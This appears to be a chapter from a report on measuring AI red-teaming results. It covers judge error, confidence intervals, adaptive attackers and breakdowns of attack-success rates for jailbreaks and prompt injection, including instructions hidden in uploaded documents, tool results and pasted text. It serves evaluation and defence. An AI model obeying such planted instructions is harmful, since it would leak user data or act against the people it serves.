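Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, the judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe replies and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. The study's attack-success rates were therefore too high, whereas the FAR.AI judge's rates would usually be too low. Evaluators have to label some replies to find out which way a judge errs.

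*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results. It checks four widely used judges against 6,642 human labels of replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. The judges did little better than chance on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the target and the type of harm. One judge correctly classified 45% of one model's replies to plain requests and 58% of another's. However, people labelled only replies that a further judge had flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the four judges would do better on a complete log.

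If a goal is impossible to reach but the judge has a false positive rate of 5%, 50 independent tries have a 92% chance of producing at least one false success. Judge errors alone can therefore push ASR@k towards 100% as the number of tries grows. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on repetition had the highest success rate before correction for judge errors and the lowest after it. Using several judges doesn't reliably solve this, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. It is safer to have a person confirm at least one success for every goal that the log counts as reached.

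### Prompts that ask for nothing harmful

A category's success rate can't be trusted if its prompts are badly chosen, even if the judge is perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues audited the ten "Political Activities" prompts in the set that Chu and colleagues had used to compare jailbreaks, checking each against the OpenAI usage policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one prompt would clearly have violated the policy. Seven prompts were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

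Several prompts only asked whether the model could do something. Another asked for persuasive scripts for calling constituents, while the policy prohibited campaign material aimed at specific demographic groups. A model that refused the one request that clearly violated the policy and helped with the other nine would have a 90% attack-success rate without clearly breaking the policy. Chu and colleagues had reported a rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the highest of any category, and treated it as a failure to enforce the policy, a conclusion that the audit makes very hard to defend.

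An easy way to find harmless prompts is to send each one without any attack. In the same set, some categories had success rates of 80% to 94% even then. Rates that high could mean that the model is unsafe or that the requests are harmless, so someone has to read them.

Timm and colleagues chose their prompts more carefully. Two specialists rated each of 180 technical requests on whether it was feasible, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary legitimate uses, and whether it could be rephrased innocently without changing its substance. The team revised requests that fell short and confirmed that the models refused almost all the chemistry and explosives requests without a jailbreak. Still, the specialists disagreed more often about those two subjects, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary industrial and teaching material.

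Bad prompts can also lower a rate. If half of the bank's data-extraction attempts asked for records that the test database didn't contain, those attempts could not have succeeded, and the 0% would be partly a result of the prompts. Even when every prompt is valid, difficulty affects the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues compare some tests to giving a novice exam in one category and a graduate exam in another, which would produce different rates even for a model that was equally careful in both.

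### Too few attempts

The bank's 45% for hidden instructions rests on 9 successes in 20 attempts. Another 20 attempts of the same kind could easily have produced 6 successes or 12. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For 9 out of 20, the range is about 26% to 66%. The team can say the weakness is serious, but not whether one attack in three works or two in three.

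That range comes from the Wilson method, a standard choice for proportions. It includes every true rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The simpler textbook formula uses the observed rate in place of p to calculate the standard error. With no successes, that error is zero, so the formula gives the bank's data-extraction row an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 20 attempts can't establish that the true rate is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

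If 0 out of 20 attack attempts succeed, the team can still calculate an upper bound on the true success rate, p. If the attempts are independent, all 20 fail with probability (1 − p)^20. A true rate of 10% would produce 20 straight failures about 12% of the time, so the team can't rule it out. The 95% upper bound is about 14%, the rate at which this probability falls to 5%.

The *rule of three* gives nearly the same answer without a calculator. For n failures in a row, the bound is the p that satisfies

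(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With no successes in 20 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 15%, and with none in 300 it is 1%. Kaur, who traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1% requires 299 clean prompts. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000.

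Kaur also shows that a clean result is much weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. Suppose a test checks whether a repair has halved the harm rate, and 520 prompts produce no harm. If the rate was 1% before the repair, this result shifts the odds by a factor of about 14 in favor of 0.5% over an unchanged 1%. If the rate was 0.1%, the same result shifts the odds in favor of 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3, which is almost no evidence.

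Small samples also limit what a team knows about its judge. Timm and colleagues found no false positives among 20 failed biological attacks, and they give an upper limit of 16.1% for the true FPR. (It is higher than 14% because they use a two-sided Wilson interval.)

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. In the earlier example, where a true rate of 1% is measured as 5.85%, 10,000 attempts would give an interval of roughly 5.4% to 6.3%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate.

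### Repeated runs of one goal

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent, but the bank's were not. The 20 attempts with hidden instructions were four tries at each of five goals. Some goals were much easier than others, so knowing the goal helps predict the outcome. After three failures at goal E, a fourth try adds much less information about the category than a first try at a new goal would.

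Ecologists call the mistake of counting such repeats as separate observations *pseudoreplication*. Survey statisticians measure its cost with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to repeated prompts:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of attempts per goal and ρ (rho) is the correlation between attempts at the same goal. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0, repeated attempts are as informative as attempts at new goals, but if ρ is 1, every attempt at a goal has the same outcome, so each goal counts only once. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a standard error that varies between these two extremes depending on how strongly the results for each goal agree.

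In the bank's log, ρ is about 0.19, which gives a design effect of 1.6. The 20 attempts therefore provide about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the interval widens from 26–66% to about 22–70%. But five goals are too few to estimate ρ well. If ρ were 1, the interval would be about 14–80%.

The effect can be larger when every attack fails. Suppose the 20 data-extraction attempts were also four tries at each of five goals, and the agent always responded to a given goal in the same way. The team then has only five independent failed attacks, and the upper bound rises from 14% to 45%. If the team had sent one prompt 20 times to an agent that always gives the same answer, it would have one observation and an upper bound of 95%.

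Software can make the adjustment by resampling whole goals instead of single attempts, as the library described in *evalci* (2026) does. This works poorly with very few goals, and *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for a related method. With a single goal, the resampled interval shrinks to a point, and *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns against reading that as certainty. *Cortex* also counts an attack that adapts over several passes as one trial, however many messages it contains.

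Repeated attempts at the same goal help show how often attacks on that goal succeed, and ASR@k can't be measured without them. But for a category's overall rate, trying 20 different goals once each usually gives a better estimate than trying five goals four times each.

### Weak attackers

Everything so far concerns how well the log records the team's attacks. A different attacker may get a very different success rate in the same category.

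The clearest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which retested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The reported attack-success rates were originally near zero for most of them. The original tests mostly used fixed collections of known attacks or automated attacks with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues kept the original evaluation procedures but gave large computing budgets to adaptive attackers, who change their approach in response to the defence. The attack-success rate exceeded 90% for most of the twelve. For one defence, it rose from 2% to 96% on the same kind of agent tasks. The exceptions included a filter called PIGuard, at 71%.

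The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while an automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so a lenient judge can't explain the results.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken but didn't measure how much effort it took, so their 90% success rate doesn't predict what ordinary criminals would achieve. The study shows that a near-zero rate may reflect the attacker's limitations more than the target's strength. All twelve defences had already been tested in the relevant category, so someone who checked only whether testing had happened would have found nothing wrong.

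Later work supports this. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a study of eight further defences for AI agents, in which adaptive attackers with full access to the model had success rates above 50% against every one. Timm and colleagues compared 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques with 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. They counted a combination as "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one harm category.

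| Target | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

For the last two models, the rule of three puts the share of universal jailbreaks among such random combinations below about 0.3%. That is an achievement for their developers, but the bound applies only to combinations from that pool. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies because they were too expensive to run at this scale. Franco's adaptive tree search, described earlier, succeeded in about 5% of attempts against Fable 5, although it only had to get the model to comply with one request at a time.

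A failed attack is stronger evidence that a system is sound when the attack is much more likely to succeed against a vulnerable system than a sound one. If it is equally likely to succeed against both, its failure is not evidence either way. Kaur illustrates this with an invented campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against a vulnerable system and 10% of the time against a sound one. If that campaign fails once, the odds that the system is vulnerable fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts that provokes harm 0.1% of the time in the vulnerable system and 0.05% in the sound one would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as far.

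### What a low rate supports

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Nasr and colleagues similarly hold that an evaluation can't prove a defence is robust, and that evaluators can at best try hard to break it and fail. Statistics can still give an upper bound on how often a particular kind of attack works, but the bound holds only for attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker can choose others.

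For data extraction, the bank could therefore report that its team found no leak in 20 attempts on this version of the agent. If the attempts were independent and the judge caught every leak, the true rate for attacks like these is probably below 14%. If the judge misses the same share of successes as FAR.AI's did overall, the bound rises to about 18%. Neither figure covers an attacker with better methods or rules out a leak that occurs once in a thousand tries.

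High success rates are easier to defend than low ones. The bank may be unsure whether hidden instructions work 26% or 66% of the time, but once a person has confirmed that one of the nine successes caused real harm, the bank knows the weakness exists. Testing with a larger sample or a better attacker wouldn't change that.

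## What does a breakdown by category show that the overall rate hides?

The bank's red team broke its agent in 5.5% of attempts overall, and in 45% of attempts that hid instructions in an uploaded document. Only 20 of the 400 attempts used hidden instructions, but they produced 9 of the 22 successes. A manager who sees only the overall rate will think that attacks on this agent nearly always fail, and will miss its weakness to hidden instructions.

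The pooled rate is a weighted average of the category rates, in which each category's weight is its share of the attempts:

pooled ASR = (n₁/N) × r₁ + (n₂/N) × r₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of attempts in a category, r₁ is the success rate in that category, and N is the total number of attempts. Direct requests make up half of the attempts and succeed 2% of the time, so they contribute 1 percentage point to the overall rate. Role-play adds 1.5 points and encoded text adds 0.75. Hidden instructions make up a twentieth of the attempts and succeed 45% of the time, so they add 2.25 points, which brings the overall rate to 5.5%.

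### The mix of attempts

The weights depend on how the team spent its time, not on the agent. Suppose the team makes 400 more direct requests, which are easy to automate, and 2% of them succeed as before. The total is now 30 successes in 800 attempts, and the pooled rate has fallen from 5.5% to 3.75%. Another 600 direct requests would lower it to 3%, even though the agent would be just as vulnerable as before.

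The mix of attempts can also make an improved agent look worse. Suppose the engineers cut the success rate of hidden instructions from 45% to 30%, and the team makes 200 attempts in that category instead of 20 because it was a known weakness. If the other rows are unchanged, the log now has 73 successes in 580 attempts. The pooled rate is 12.6%, more than double what it was before the repair. In the extreme case, called Simpson's paradox, the pooled rate gets worse even though every category improves.

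Demographers have the same difficulty when they compare death rates in young and old populations. They solve it by applying one fixed set of weights to both, which also works here. With the original log's weights, the repaired agent's attack-success rate is 4.75%, down from 5.5%, which is at least a change in the right direction.

### Four ways to combine the categories

Fixed weights still have to come from somewhere, and different weights suit different decisions.

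| Summary | Original log | After 400 more direct requests | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | 5.5% | 3.75% | Whether a new version does better on an unchanged set of tests |
| Unweighted mean | 11.6% | 11.6% | Which of two targets to choose, when nobody knows what attacks to expect |
| Severity-weighted mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | Which repairs to pay for first |
| Worst category | 45% | 45% | Whether to release the system |

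If the mix of attempts resembles the attacks the bank receives, the pooled rate also estimates the share of those attacks that will succeed. That estimate goes out of date as soon as attackers find out which method works and switch to it.

The unweighted mean depends on how the team defined the categories. If the team split direct requests into four categories by subject, each with a rate of 2%, the mean over the tested categories would drop from 11.6% to 8%. The team can compare two targets on this measure only if it used the same list of categories for both.

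The severity-weighted mean in the table uses the bank's assumed weights of 1 each for direct requests, role-play and encoded text, 5 for hidden instructions and 10 for data extraction. Multiplying each rate by its weight, adding the results and dividing by the sum of the weights gives 238/18 = 13.2%. Hidden instructions account for 225 of the 238 points, so the repair money should go there.

Data extraction has a measured rate of 0%, so giving it a heavy weight lowers the severity-weighted mean, which makes the system look safer. If the bank decided that leaks of customer data mattered less and cut their weight from 10 to 1, the mean would rise to 26.4%. With the original weights, using the 14% upper bound for data extraction instead of 0% gives a mean of 21%. A team that uses severity weights should calculate the mean with both the measured rate and the upper bound.

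The worst-category rate fits a release decision because attackers can choose their method. An attacker who knows about the documents has no reason to try direct requests. But the worst category may be a trivial one, such as rude replies, so it makes sense to report the worst rate at each level of severity. The worst-category rate also covers only the categories that the team tested.

### One model in several settings

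Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, reports prompt injection results separately for each setting where the model works as an agent. (A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities and safety tests.) In the coding tests, an automated attacker called Shade, made by the security company Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each goal and never succeeded, even with no safeguards around the model.

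In the computer-use tests, the model operated a graphical desktop by looking at the screen and clicking. With extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) and no safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker achieved 78.6% of the goals within 200 attempts. Anthropic's safeguards lowered these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%.

The coding and computer-use tests did not use equally strong attackers, so VentureBeat overstated what they can show when it described the same attack moving from one setting to the other. Opus 4.5, the previous model, had already reached a 0% attack-success rate on an older computer-use test with extended thinking, so Anthropic and Gray Swan replaced the attacker with a stronger one. Against the old attacker, Opus 4.6 also scored 0% with extended thinking. The new attacker therefore accounts for the whole rise from 0% to 78.6%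 in computer use, and these figures don't show how the model would have done in coding against an equally improved attacker.

The samples were also small. The percentages are consistent with 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic gives for the later version of the test, and a result of 11 out of 14 has a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 92%. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the test scenarios were simple and the model always came across the planted text.

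These figures are now out of date. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has results for the same kinds of setting. The table shows them beside those for Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. Both models were tested with thinking on and without safeguards.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 5: attempts that worked | Opus 5: scenarios breached | Mythos 5: attempts that worked | Mythos 5: scenarios breached |
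|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |

Mythos 5 is a real example of the bank's problem. Nearly a third of the browser attacks on it worked, but its attack-success rates in coding and computer use are below 1%, and those two settings supply about 90% of the attempts. Pooling all three settings would give a rate of roughly 3.7%, which hides the browser result.

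The breakdown by safeguards matters just as much. With Anthropic's strongest protections, none of the browser attacks succeeded against either model. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the browser test, always has at least some protection. The 29.7% rate therefore describes the model without safeguards, and it matters much more to a developer who builds a browser agent without those protections than to a Cowork user.

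For Opus 5, coding and computer use have almost the same attack-success rate per attempt. But the roughly 45 successes in coding were spread over 13 scenarios, while all of the roughly 15 in computer use came from a single scenario. Engineers could study that one scenario and perhaps fix it, whereas the coding failures are more scattered. Coding is now the weakest of the three settings by share of scenarios breached.

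Coding results are comparable only between models in the same card, because the attacker clearly became much stronger between tests. Attacks achieved no goals against Opus 4.6 and succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios against Opus 5, but this doesn't show that coding got worse. For the later test, Gray Swan's attacker had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models. Attacks on Opus 4.8, which came out between the two, succeeded in 23 of the 40 scenarios with thinking and 38 without it.

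Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also calls it more resistant than its predecessor. The 78.6% figure for computer use comes from a test of a model that several others have since replaced, so it doesn't measure how vulnerable Anthropic's current models are.

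### Tasks, subjects and models

A rate can be broken down by task as well as by settings, as the US AI Safety Institute did in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. It tested how often an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, obeyed malicious instructions planted in its data. The attacks worked 57% of the time on average across five tasks, and the average rose to 80% after 25 tries at each task. But the rates varied widely between tasks, and the tasks differed in how much damage they would do. Someone deciding whether the agent may handle sensitive files would learn more from the rate for the task that steals files than from the average.

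A breakdown by subject can show where a developer has concentrated its protections. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives separate rates for jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. Each figure is the chance that a single attempt works. These three models were among the newest in November 2026.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
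| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

All three models have a higher attack-success rate on biology than on chemistry, but that could be because the biology prompts are better attacks. Comparing models on the same subject avoids this problem. Astra's rate is about a quarter of Neon's on chemistry and about half of Neon's on biology, so its lead is much larger on chemistry. A single "weapons" category would average the two subjects and hide this difference.

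A new model can improve in some categories and get worse in others. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5's performance on its standard safeguards evaluations as broadly comparable to Opus 5's. In longer conversations, however, Anthropic found that the new model handled biological-weapons requests better, and requests about surveillance and influence operations worse. A customer worried about stalking would want to know about the surveillance result but couldn't learn it from the phrase "broadly comparable".

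When a red team attacks several models, the pooled rate also depends on which models got the most attempts. In a Gray Swan competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026, the success rate per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If entrants had concentrated on the models that were easier to attack, the overall rate would have gone up without any model becoming weaker.

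### Choosing a threshold

Once the rates are separate, someone has to decide which are too high. If the bank calls a category weak when more than half of the attempts succeed, hidden instructions, at 45%, would not count as weak. Yet if every attempt has a 45% chance of success, an attacker who sends two documents has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

A more defensible way to set each threshold is to start from the harm the bank could tolerate. Suppose it expects 1,000 attempts a month in each category. If it can tolerate 50 rude replies a month, the threshold for rudeness is 5%. If it can tolerate one leaked customer account a year, the threshold for data extraction is one success in 12,000 attempts, or about 0.008%. A 50% threshold would allow 6,000 leaks a year.

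The bank could also start from a determined attacker. If an attacker with 100 tries at one goal should have at most a 5% chance of reaching it, the threshold p for a single try follows from the formula for repeated attempts:

p = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/100) ≈ 0.05%

This threshold is conservative if some goals are harder than others, but too lenient if the attacker learns from each failure.

Thresholds this low are hard to check. By the rule of three, a team would need about 6,000 attempts without a successful attack to show that a rate is below 0.05%, and about 36,000 for the bank's limit on leaks. Few teams will do that by hand for every category. The bank can instead limit the damage a successful attack does, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment, and then accept a higher threshold for the model itself.

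Since each measured rate is uncertain, there should be three possible verdicts. A category is weak if its whole confidence interval lies above the threshold, acceptable if the whole interval lies below it, and undecided otherwise. With a threshold of 10%, and treating the attempts as independent, the bank's log gives:

| Category | Measured rate | 95% interval | Verdict at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
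| Direct requests | 2% | 0.8% to 5% | Acceptable |
| Role-play | 6% | 2.8% to 12.5% | Undecided |
| Encoded text | 5% | 1.7% to 13.7% | Undecided |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 45% | 26% to 66% | Weak |
| Data extraction | 0% | 0% to 16% | Undecided |

Data extraction has the lowest measured rate, but the team has made too few attempts to call that rate acceptable even at a 10% threshold, which would be far too high for a harm this serious. (The 16% is the two-sided counterpart of the earlier 14%.)

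The bank should fix its thresholds before it sees the results. Afterwards it is tempting to draw the line just above the worst category.

### False alarms in small categories

The more categories a team compares, the more likely it is that one of them will look bad by chance. If a target has 20 categories, each with a true success rate of 5%, and a team makes 20 attempts in each, the expected number of successes per category is one. The chance that a particular category has three or more, a measured rate of at least 15%, is 7.5%. But the chance that at least one of the 20 categories has three or more is 1 − (1 − 0.075)^20, or about 79%, so the team will probably report a "weak category" in a target that has none. The worst-category rate therefore tends to be too high, particularly if each category has few attempts.

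Statisticians usually respond by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison. If the team raised its alarm line from three successes to five, the chance of any false alarm would fall to about 5%. But the chance of detecting a category with a true rate of 15%, three times that of the others, would fall from 60% to 17%. The higher line seems worse for a red team, because a missed weakness may lead to a breach, while a false alarm takes only an afternoon of retesting.

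It is better to keep the sensitive threshold and retest every category that crosses it, using new attempts. Suppose the team makes 100 more attempts in each of these categories and confirms the alarm if ten or more succeed. The alarm will be confirmed about 3% of the time for a category with a true rate of 5%, and about 94% of the time for one with a true rate of 15%. The team has to count only the new attempts, because adding the old ones would keep the lucky results that set off the alarm in the total.

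Real breakdowns contain small surprises. When Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 5 in the computer-use test without thinking, the attack-success rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43%. That is one more success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic rightly treats as noise. A larger surprise was that Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable with extended thinking in a tool-use test with 19 scenarios. Within 100 attempts, 21.7% of attacks succeeded with extended thinking and 14.8% without it. Anthropic didn't see this pattern in its other prompt-injection tests and concluded that it had no evidence of a systematic regression, but it kept investigating. That was a reasonable response to one unexpected result among dozens of comparisons.

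### Weak parts of broad categories

False alarms are a reason to use fewer, larger categories, but a large category can hide a weakness just as the overall rate can. Suppose 10 of the bank's 20 documents were PDFs and all nine successes came from PDFs. The 45% would then be an average of 90% for PDFs and 0% for everything else, and the engineers would know to look at the software that reads PDFs.

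"Prompt injection" is often too broad a category. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for direct attacks (typed into the chat) and indirect ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks and 3.77% of the indirect ones. With equal numbers of both, the combined rate would be 1.9%, about half the indirect rate, which is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

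Even a single category, such as indirect prompt injection, can include attacks that produce opposite rankings of the same models. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna was the most resistant of three versions, with an attack-success rate of 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. The indirect-injection benchmark in Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reverses that order. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. Both rankings could be right, because the tests used different attacks and numbers of attempts. But a buyer who looked only at the category name could pick either Luna or Sol as the safest.

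Sometimes a model's weakness lies just outside a category's definition. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic defined prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, the text a model fetches with its tools. But users also paste text into the chat, such as an email they want summarised, and that text can contain hidden instructions. Digital Matters, a technology blog, pointed out in *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on the prompt-injection evaluations but was more likely than earlier models to obey malicious instructions in pasted text. The blog looked for a figure showing how large this regression was and found none.

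Anthropic disclosed the problem in the card's executive summary, and its guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, recommends marking pasted text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's own request. If the bank's staff paste customers' letters into the agent, the bank needs a separate row for pasted text, because a good result for uploaded documents may not carry over.

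## How is coverage defined and measured?

A coverage figure depends on the list of attack categories used to calculate it. If the bank adds a row for pasted text to its list, its red team will have tried five of nine categories instead of five of eight, and coverage will drop from 62.5% to about 56% even though the agent and the log haven't changed. The figure also depends on what "coverage" means, because researchers use the word for two different quantities.

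*Test coverage* is the share of listed categories that the team tried. *Success coverage* is the share in which at least one attack worked. If one attempt is enough to count a category as tried, the bank's test coverage on the original list is 5/8, or 62.5%. Its success coverage is 4/8, or 50%, because none of the 20 attempts at data extraction worked.

Success coverage falls when the target improves. If engineers fixed every weakness except the one to hidden instructions, and the team repeated the same 400 attempts, test coverage would still be 62.5% but success coverage would be 1/8, or 12.5%. Against an agent that resisted every attack, success coverage would be zero even after a million attempts spread over all eight categories. FAR.AI's tests of Claude Fable 5, which found no universal jailbreak, came close to this case.

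Low success coverage could therefore mean that the target is strong, that the attackers were weak, or that they hardly tried. Only test coverage measures effort. It doesn't measure skill, so a category counts the same whether it was attacked well or badly.

### How many attempts count as a test

A team can report 100% test coverage after making one attempt in each category. The definition therefore needs a *minimum depth*, the number of scored attempts a category must receive to count as covered. The bank's figure depends heavily on this minimum.

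| Minimum attempts | Categories that qualify | Test coverage | Upper bound on the success rate if all those attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 8 | 62.5% | 95% |
| 20 | 5 of 8 | 62.5% | 14% |
| 30 | 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2 of 8 | 25% | 3% |
| 300 | 0 of 8 | 0% | 1% |

The last column gives the 95% bound for independent attempts, which the bank can use to choose the minimum. If it wants a clean category to mean a success rate below about 10%, it needs a minimum of 30 attempts. A coverage figure is hard to interpret without its minimum, just as ASR@k is hard to interpret without k.

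With a minimum of 30, hidden instructions no longer count as covered, even though that weakness is already visible in the log. The minimum therefore matters most where attacks fail. A team should count only different goals or clearly different attacks towards the minimum, not repeats of one prompt.

Test coverage gives a common attack and a rare one the same weight. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a measure that weights each category by how often it comes up in use:

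blind-spot mass = sum of P(x) over every category x with fewer than τ samples

Here P(x) is the probability that a case in real use belongs to category x, and τ (tau) is the minimum depth. Suppose 70% of the attacks the bank receives are direct requests, role-play or encoded text. With τ = 30, the other five of its eight categories fall short of the minimum, but they make up only 30% of attacks, so the blind-spot mass is 30%. The weights go out of date when attackers change their habits. They also ignore harm, and a rare attack may be the most harmful one. Pal and colleagues address harm with a version that multiplies each category's weight by its risk. They tested the measure on motion sensors and hospital records, so its value for red-teaming is still uncertain.

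### Definitions in published work

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measure success coverage with a high bar. They cross 14 safety policies, each describing a class of unsafe content, with eight languages, which makes 112 cells. An attacking model writes 10,000 prompts for a cell, and the cell counts as covered if more than 1,000 different prompts succeed:

coverage = cells with more than N distinct successes / (policies × languages)

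To count as distinct, a prompt must share less than a third of its two-word sequences with any earlier success, so a slight rewording doesn't qualify. The threshold amounts to a success rate above 10%. Oddly, a cell would count as uncovered even if 900 different jailbreaks worked in it. If the bank applied the 10% threshold to its own log, only hidden instructions would meet it, and the bank's coverage would be 1/8. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that higher coverage indicates either a better red team or a less safe target.

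In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) set a lower bar for coverage. They list six threats, including data theft and tool misuse, and count a threat as covered once the most successful attack scores above a detection threshold. Their automated search must cover all six, so that it doesn't produce endless variants of one jailbreak. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, it found 47 vulnerabilities across all six threats. But if a target had no weakness to one of the threats, a search with this requirement could never finish.

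Damianakis and Psounis define coverage by technique instead of by harm, as the share of listed techniques that appear in at least one successful prompt injection. An attacker with more successes will usually have used more techniques, so Damianakis and Psounis compare attackers on equal numbers of successes. If all attackers also face the same target, success coverage is a fair measure of the range of techniques each attacker uses successfully.

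*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2026) uses "coverage" to refer to testing but gives no single formula for it. Its automated red team starts with one probe in each of 12 risk categories, then concentrates on the weaknesses it finds. A matrix of the 12 risks against nine capabilities, such as reasoning or tool use, shows which of the 108 combinations have few or no tests. A dash in the results means there was no observation.

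The matrix can expose gaps in existing tests. Zhang and colleagues replayed stored prompts from three public benchmarks against seven models. For six of the models, the replay gave results for only three of the nine capabilities, while their adaptive method gave results for all nine.

One of their runs also shows why a single probe per category is too few. The first 12 probes covered every risk and found no failure. The 13th found a failure in a category where the opening scan had found none. Of the 87 probes after the scan, 58 went to the two weakest categories, so the other ten averaged about four attempts each, including the scan. Test coverage was 100% after 12 probes if one attempt per category is enough, but with a minimum of 30 it could not have exceeded 3/12 even after all 99.

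### Building the list

Calculating coverage requires a taxonomy of risks as the denominator, and many studies don't have one. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Sixty-six reported an attack-success rate, and only 11 assessed the diversity of the attacks. Nineteen used no taxonomy of risks, so nobody can calculate what share of the risks they tested. The proportion of all red-teaming studies without a taxonomy may be higher, because Wan and colleagues found the papers by searching for "red teaming" together with "framework", "taxonomy" or "guideline".

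A list can classify attacks by the harm the attacker wants, the technique, the route of entry, the language, or the capability that the attack exploits. The bank's list mixes these. Data extraction is a harm, role-play is a technique, an uploaded document is a route, and "other languages" refers to language. An uploaded document containing a role-play in Polish that asks for another customer's data could belong to all four rows, so the team needs a rule for where to log it. Zhang and colleagues give every probe one primary risk and one primary capability, with optional tags for the rest.

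A cleaner solution is to put different axes on different sides of a table. Suppose the bank removes "other languages" from its list and crosses the remaining seven categories with English, Spanish and Polish, which makes 21 cells. All 400 attempts were in English, so the team has tested 5 of the 21 cells, or 24%. This smaller figure is more informative because it also accounts for untested combinations, such as hidden instructions in Polish.

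Teams can write the list of risk categories first and then devise attacks for each, or collect attacks first and sort them afterwards. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) recommends starting with the list, because attacks collected first tend to cover risks unevenly, with too few tests for rare ones. Even a category with many tests can omit an important risk. Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) found in *ASTRAL* that only one of the 839 entries about drugs in a safety dataset mentioned fentanyl, the leading cause of drug deaths at the time.

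### Too many cells

Every new axis multiplies the number of cells. Ugarte and colleagues cross 14 categories of harm with six writing styles (slang, say, or misspellings) and five techniques of persuasion:

14 × 6 × 5 = 420

With 30 attempts in each cell, a full test takes 12,600 attempts. If the team tests in eight languages, there are 3,360 cells and the test takes 100,800 attempts.

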